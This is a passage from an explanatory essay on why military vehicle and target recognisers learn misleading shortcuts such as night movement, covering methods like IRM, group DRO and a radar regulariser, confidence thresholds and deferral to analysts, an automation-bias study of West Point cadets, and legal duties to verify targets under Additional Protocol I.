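The invented district before and during the harvest can serve as two environments. The builder first balances each set so that half the vehicles are hostile. In the balanced sets, 90 per cent of the vehicles moving at night are hostile before the harvest and 75 per cent during it. A rule based on night movement therefore fails the condition, because no single estimate is best in both sets. A rule based on an apparent weapon satisfies it, because about 99 per cent of the vehicles with one are hostile in both.

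Without the balancing step, the condition, taken literally, would rule out the weapon as well. A weapon is a symptom of hostile status, so what it implies about a vehicle depends on how common fighters are in the area. If 1 per cent of vehicles are hostile, a vehicle with an apparent weapon has a 41 per cent chance of being hostile. If 10 per cent are, the chance is 89 per cent.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also needs training environments where the shortcut's reliability varies. If the hostile examples in every district come from night raids and the civilian examples from daytime traffic surveys, darkness predicts the label equally well everywhere, so IRM keeps it. A builder therefore needs some of the same varied data that would have weakened the shortcut in ordinary training. Even when IRM works as intended, the rule it learns may catch fewer fighters. In the district, a rule based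 only on the weapon misses six of the 20 hostile vehicles.

### Do the gains survive realistic conditions?

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that independent comparisons of methods like these often report mixed results, and in some of them ordinary training did as well as the special methods or better. Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and last-layer retraining under harder conditions than most earlier work. Their training sets were small and had very strong shortcuts, which were also in the validation set, the held-out data that builders use to choose between versions of a model. They described IRM but didn't test it.

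Delzer and Bender compared the two methods with three that use explanations of a network's output. These three generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It edits an image just enough to change the network's answer, which can expose a shortcut, then adds edited images to the training data to break the spurious correlation. Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced this method, so a test by another team would be more convincing. To make the comparison even, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. Builders normally use it from the start of training, so the study may understate how well it works.

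The edited images need correct labels, which would be a problem for anyone building a military detector. A person can see whether someone in an edited portrait is smiling, but if the software darkens the sky behind a pickup, nobody can tell from the edited image whether the driver is a fighter.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining need group labels for at least some examples, so someone has to know which feature is misleading and mark where it occurs. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this with spectral relevance analysis, which makes a heatmap of the regions that influenced the output for each image, then groups similar heatmaps into clusters. In one of their datasets, a network had to recognise smiles in watermarked photographs, and the watermark was usually bolder when the person was smiling. The heatmaps exposed the watermark because it sat in one corner. The clustering struggled with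 more complex features and with very small minority groups. Darkness covers the whole frame, so a heatmap of a night scene might not show whether a detector had used the darkness or the truck.

Choosing a model is even harder when the minority group is tiny. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the group labels are known. It reports the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compared on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. It selected the best version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that don't use group labels in training. That makes the comparison fair between methods, but a builder without those labels couldn't choose models this way.

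Suppose a validation set contains only five civilian vehicles at night. One detector classifies 80 per cent of such vehicles correctly in the long run, and another 60 per cent. If each detector's results on the five vehicles are independent, the worse detector will match or beat the better one about 36 per cent of the time. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity of examples made the choice of model and training settings unreliable, and they consider it a significant obstacle to using these methods where safety matters.

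### A regulariser for radar images

Dong and colleagues developed a method specifically for radar recognition. A regulariser is a term that builders add to the loss to favour some solutions over others. Theirs uses a second network to assign a weight to each feature that the recogniser extracts. The aim is to give large weights to features of the vehicle and small ones to features of the ground. The total loss is

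L_total = L_ce + λ Σ L_cr,

where L_ce is the ordinary classification loss, each L_cr is a classification loss on reweighted features, and λ sets how much the new terms count. A λ of 0.1 worked best among the five values they tried.

They tested it only on MSTAR. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the usual test.

| Network | Without the regulariser | With the regulariser | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
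| Simple convolutional network | 91.5 | 95.6 | 4.2 |
| VGG16 | 92.8 | 98.6 | 5.8 |
| ResNet18 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 2.5 |
| A-ConvNet | 98.4 | 99.2 | 0.9 |

A-ConvNet gained least, but its training already used many randomly shifted crops of each image, which also vary the background. On four vehicle types seen from 30 degrees, the regulariser raised VGG16's accuracy from 96.4 to 98.4 per cent. On T-72 tanks configured differently from the one in training, it raised overall accuracy from 90.9 to 94.0 per cent, with a gain of 7.5 percentage points for one tank and half a point for another.

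Despite these results, the networks may still use the ground, since a recogniser that relies on it can score well on MSTAR. Dong and colleagues didn't test their networks on swapped backgrounds, which would have been the most direct check.

The formula gives another reason for doubt, because the second network learns its weights by reducing classification error on the same images and labels. The loss does not mark any features as belonging to the ground, so if the brightness of the grass predicts the vehicle type, a large weight for that feature can reduce the loss. The extra network also makes the recogniser bigger, which may account for some of the gain. In Shaya's experiments, hiding the ground improved accuracy on vehicles in new scenes. Testing this recogniser on such scenes would help to separate these explanations.

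### Why a high confidence threshold isn't enough

Even a well-trained recogniser will encounter things it can't identify, and it would be safer for it to give no answer in those cases. The simplest way to do this is to ignore every answer that scores below a high threshold, such as 99 per cent.

In the invented district, a threshold of 99 per cent would remove most of the false alarms, leaving only the 43 vehicles that move at night with an apparent weapon. But about 30 of these are civilian, even though the detector gives each one at least a 99 per cent probability of being hostile. A higher threshold keeps the cases that best fit the detector's rule, including civilians who fit it perfectly because the rule is bad.

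A threshold can do even less about objects that are missing from the training data. Most recognisers compute a raw value z for each category and convert it into a score with the formula

score for category k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all categories. The scores always add up to 100 per cent, so an object that belongs to none of the categories still has to receive 100 per cent between them. Only the differences between raw values count. If a recogniser knows just tanks and howitzers, raw values of 10 and 5 give "tank" a score of 99.3 per cent. Values of 1 and −4 give exactly the same score, although the image matches both categories much less well. A bus can therefore be a poor match for a tank and still get a very high score, because it is an even poorer match for a howitzer. The recogniser in the Air Force's missile trial was similarly overconfident.

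### Rejecting unknown objects and deferring to an analyst

A recogniser can instead measure how far a new image is from those in its reference library. It converts each image to a list of numbers, as the network of Flynn and colleagues did, and calculates the distance from the new image's list to the nearest one from training. It labels the image "unknown" if that distance exceeds a limit, which the builder might set so that 95 per cent of new images of known vehicles fall within it. At that setting, the recogniser also labels one in 20 new images of known vehicles "unknown".

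Rejection works only if the network's list of numbers for a bus differs enough from its list for a tank. A network trained only to tell tanks from howitzers may have learned nothing about windows, so it could give a bus numbers close to a tank's. Many confusers also passed the threshold in the radar tests.

A test that rejects unfamiliar objects can protect the driver of a vehicle unlike anything in the training library, but it offers little protection when civilians and fighters share indicators. A farmer's pickup on a night road may resemble hundreds of the training examples labeled "hostile". Its distance from them is then small, so the test does not reject it.

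Viewing conditions are easier to check, and Shaya found that accuracy falls sharply as the radar's angle moves away from those in the library. An army could therefore require the recogniser to pass the image to an analyst without naming the object, which engineers call deferral, whenever the angle is more than a few degrees from the nearest one in the library.

The rule has to compare the angle of a new image with the angles in the library separately for each type of vehicle. If the library contains tanks from every angle but farm trucks from only one, a check on the whole library will always find an image from a similar angle, even if it shows only a tank. The recogniser may then treat an angle that is missing from the truck images as a sign of a tank. It should defer if any vehicle that it might confuse with a target lacks images from a similar angle. This check can't be done for a vehicle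 that is missing from the library, because there are no angles to compare.

Deferral also takes up analysts' time. If a system defers 300 images a day and each takes three minutes to review, analysts need 15 hours to review them all. An analyst who sees only the same blurred image may do no better than the recogniser, so deferral helps most when the analyst can check a second source, such as a camera on another aircraft. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to defer to during the attack, so its only safe response to an unknown object is to hold fire, in keeping with the legal presumption in favour of civilians.

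Experts at a SIPRI workshop discussed a hypothetical loitering munition that attacked people but held fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures and situations. Surrenders are also rare, so training data usually contains few of them. A weapon that recognises only one gesture would attack someone who surrendered with a different one.

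### Cadets, students and a mistaken adviser

People also make mistakes when they check a machine's answers. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both in cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point.

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To make the groups similar, they included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

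Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten test rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

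Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check all three features against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). The 516 and 1,592 rounds include those in which the advice was right. When they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

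The cadets made this mistake about half as often, but the experiment can't establish that military training was the reason. They were better at the task from the beginning, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, and took the test three years later, when more people had used AI tools.

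According to the paper, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to the advice. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the figure, taken literally, would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. They were fairly good at the task, so many of these "rejections" were probably rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

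Rejecting correct advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it had not. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' caution is sensible if the testing was sound, but a detector can be extensively tested on data that contains the same shortcut as its training data. A reviewer who hears only that it was well tested would then trust it too much.

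### What the experiment leaves open

Every participant worked under a time limit, but Kahn and colleagues don't report its effect separately, so it isn't clear how much better people would do with ten minutes. They also don't measure tiredness, orders to produce more targets, or fear that hesitating will get a colleague killed. Accounts differ on how much time real reviewers get. Some officers described checks of about 20 seconds for Lavender's targets, but Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report, think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds are probably wrong.

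The experiment may have protected participants by making them commit to an answer before they received any advice, while a military analyst may first learn of a vehicle because the software has flagged it. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert. A planner makes this kind of error by relying on a program to find outdated entries in a target list and treating any entry it doesn't flag as current.

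The experiment differs from real targeting mainly in the evidence available. In the easier rounds, participants could identify the aircraft by its wings and tail, so one who looked carefully could overrule the AI. A reviewer who sees a pickup on a dark road has no comparable feature to check. If the reviewer also regards night driving as suspicious, the review repeats the detector's error. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1,000 civilian vehicles. A reviewer who judges them by unrelated evidence and is wrong 10 per cent of the time would leave 100 in danger, while one who relies on the same cue as the detector might leave 900 in danger.

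Making the detector more accurate can also make its users less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 200 correct flags in a row may not look closely at the next one. Kahn and colleagues also cite research finding that the most effective designs made users check the output independently, and that simple explanations could increase misplaced trust. An army could apply this by hiding the detector's score until the analyst has recorded a judgment and the evidence for it.

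### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. A low average rate of automation bias doesn't show what they did to check a particular target.

SIPRI argues that users breach this duty if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or taking further steps to verify the target. Negligence may be enough, even without intent to cause harm. The duty also applies during planning, and SIPRI says it arguably extends to the system's design, including the choice of training data and indicators. By that reasoning, an army that never tested its detector on civilian night traffic could have breached the duty before assessing any particular target.

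How much checking is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. A commander whose troops are under fire can do less than a planner with a list of buildings and several months. SIPRI says that the use of AI raises unanswered questions about how certain the attacker must be and what other evidence must support the output. It warns that the speed and number of recommendations could turn verification into "rubber stamping". Looking again at the image the detector has already classified would hardly count as doing everything feasible if another drone could photograph the markings on the door.

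SIPRI wants states to clarify whether the duty requires several rounds of verification with deliberate checks for bias. It also recommends that they develop the expertise to examine bias when they buy military AI, spell out what the law requires regarding bias, and consider bias when negotiating limits on military AI. These recommendations are sensible but general. None sets a maximum false-positive rate or specifies a test that a detector must pass, so a government could accept them all and still buy a system that nobody has tested on civilian traffic.

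Bruun and Bo would limit autonomous weapons, whose users may be unable to check a target after launch, to situations that don't require an assessment of human activity or characteristics. Their example of a low-risk use is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians. This limit would avoid many of the errors that shared indicators cause, because the weapon wouldn't have to distinguish a hunter with a rifle from a fighter. It would also rule out much of the intended military use of these weapons, especially against fighters without uniforms.

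### When the sensor records no difference

Suppose two identical pickups leave a village at night with their loads under tarpaulins. One carries grain and the other carries mortar shells. They are equally heavy and warm, and they take the same road at the same speed. A drone's video alone could not distinguish them.

Bayes' rule shows why no training method can help. If every possible recording E is as likely to come from a civilian vehicle as from a hostile one, then P(E | H) = P(E | C), and the formula for the probability that a vehicle is hostile reduces to

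P(H | E) = P(H).

The recording does not change the probability that a vehicle is hostile. If one vehicle in 500 is hostile, that probability is one in 500 for each of these pickups, however good the camera or the network.

Group DRO can't reliably separate hostile vehicles from civilian ones if the two look the same. Any rule based on the vehicles' appearance will flag the same share, f, of both groups. Its error rate is then 1 − f for the hostile group and f for the civilian group, and the larger of the two, which Group DRO tries to minimise, can't be lower than 50 per cent. If a detector appears to do better on its test set, either it is using something else that differs between the groups there, such as the camera or the road, or the result is luck.

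Some things that look identical on one sensor look different on another. Infrared video may not show a red cross painted on a door, while an ordinary camera might. Other things would look the same on any sensor an aircraft carries. A villager who fought yesterday and has gone back to his fields may look like a neighbour who never fought, and whether he is a lawful target may depend on an order he received or refused. Someone would have to learn about the order from a person who knew him or from an intercepted message. To tell apart two pickups with covered loads, it might be enough to stop them at a checkpoint and lift the tarpaulins, or to watch where each one unloads.
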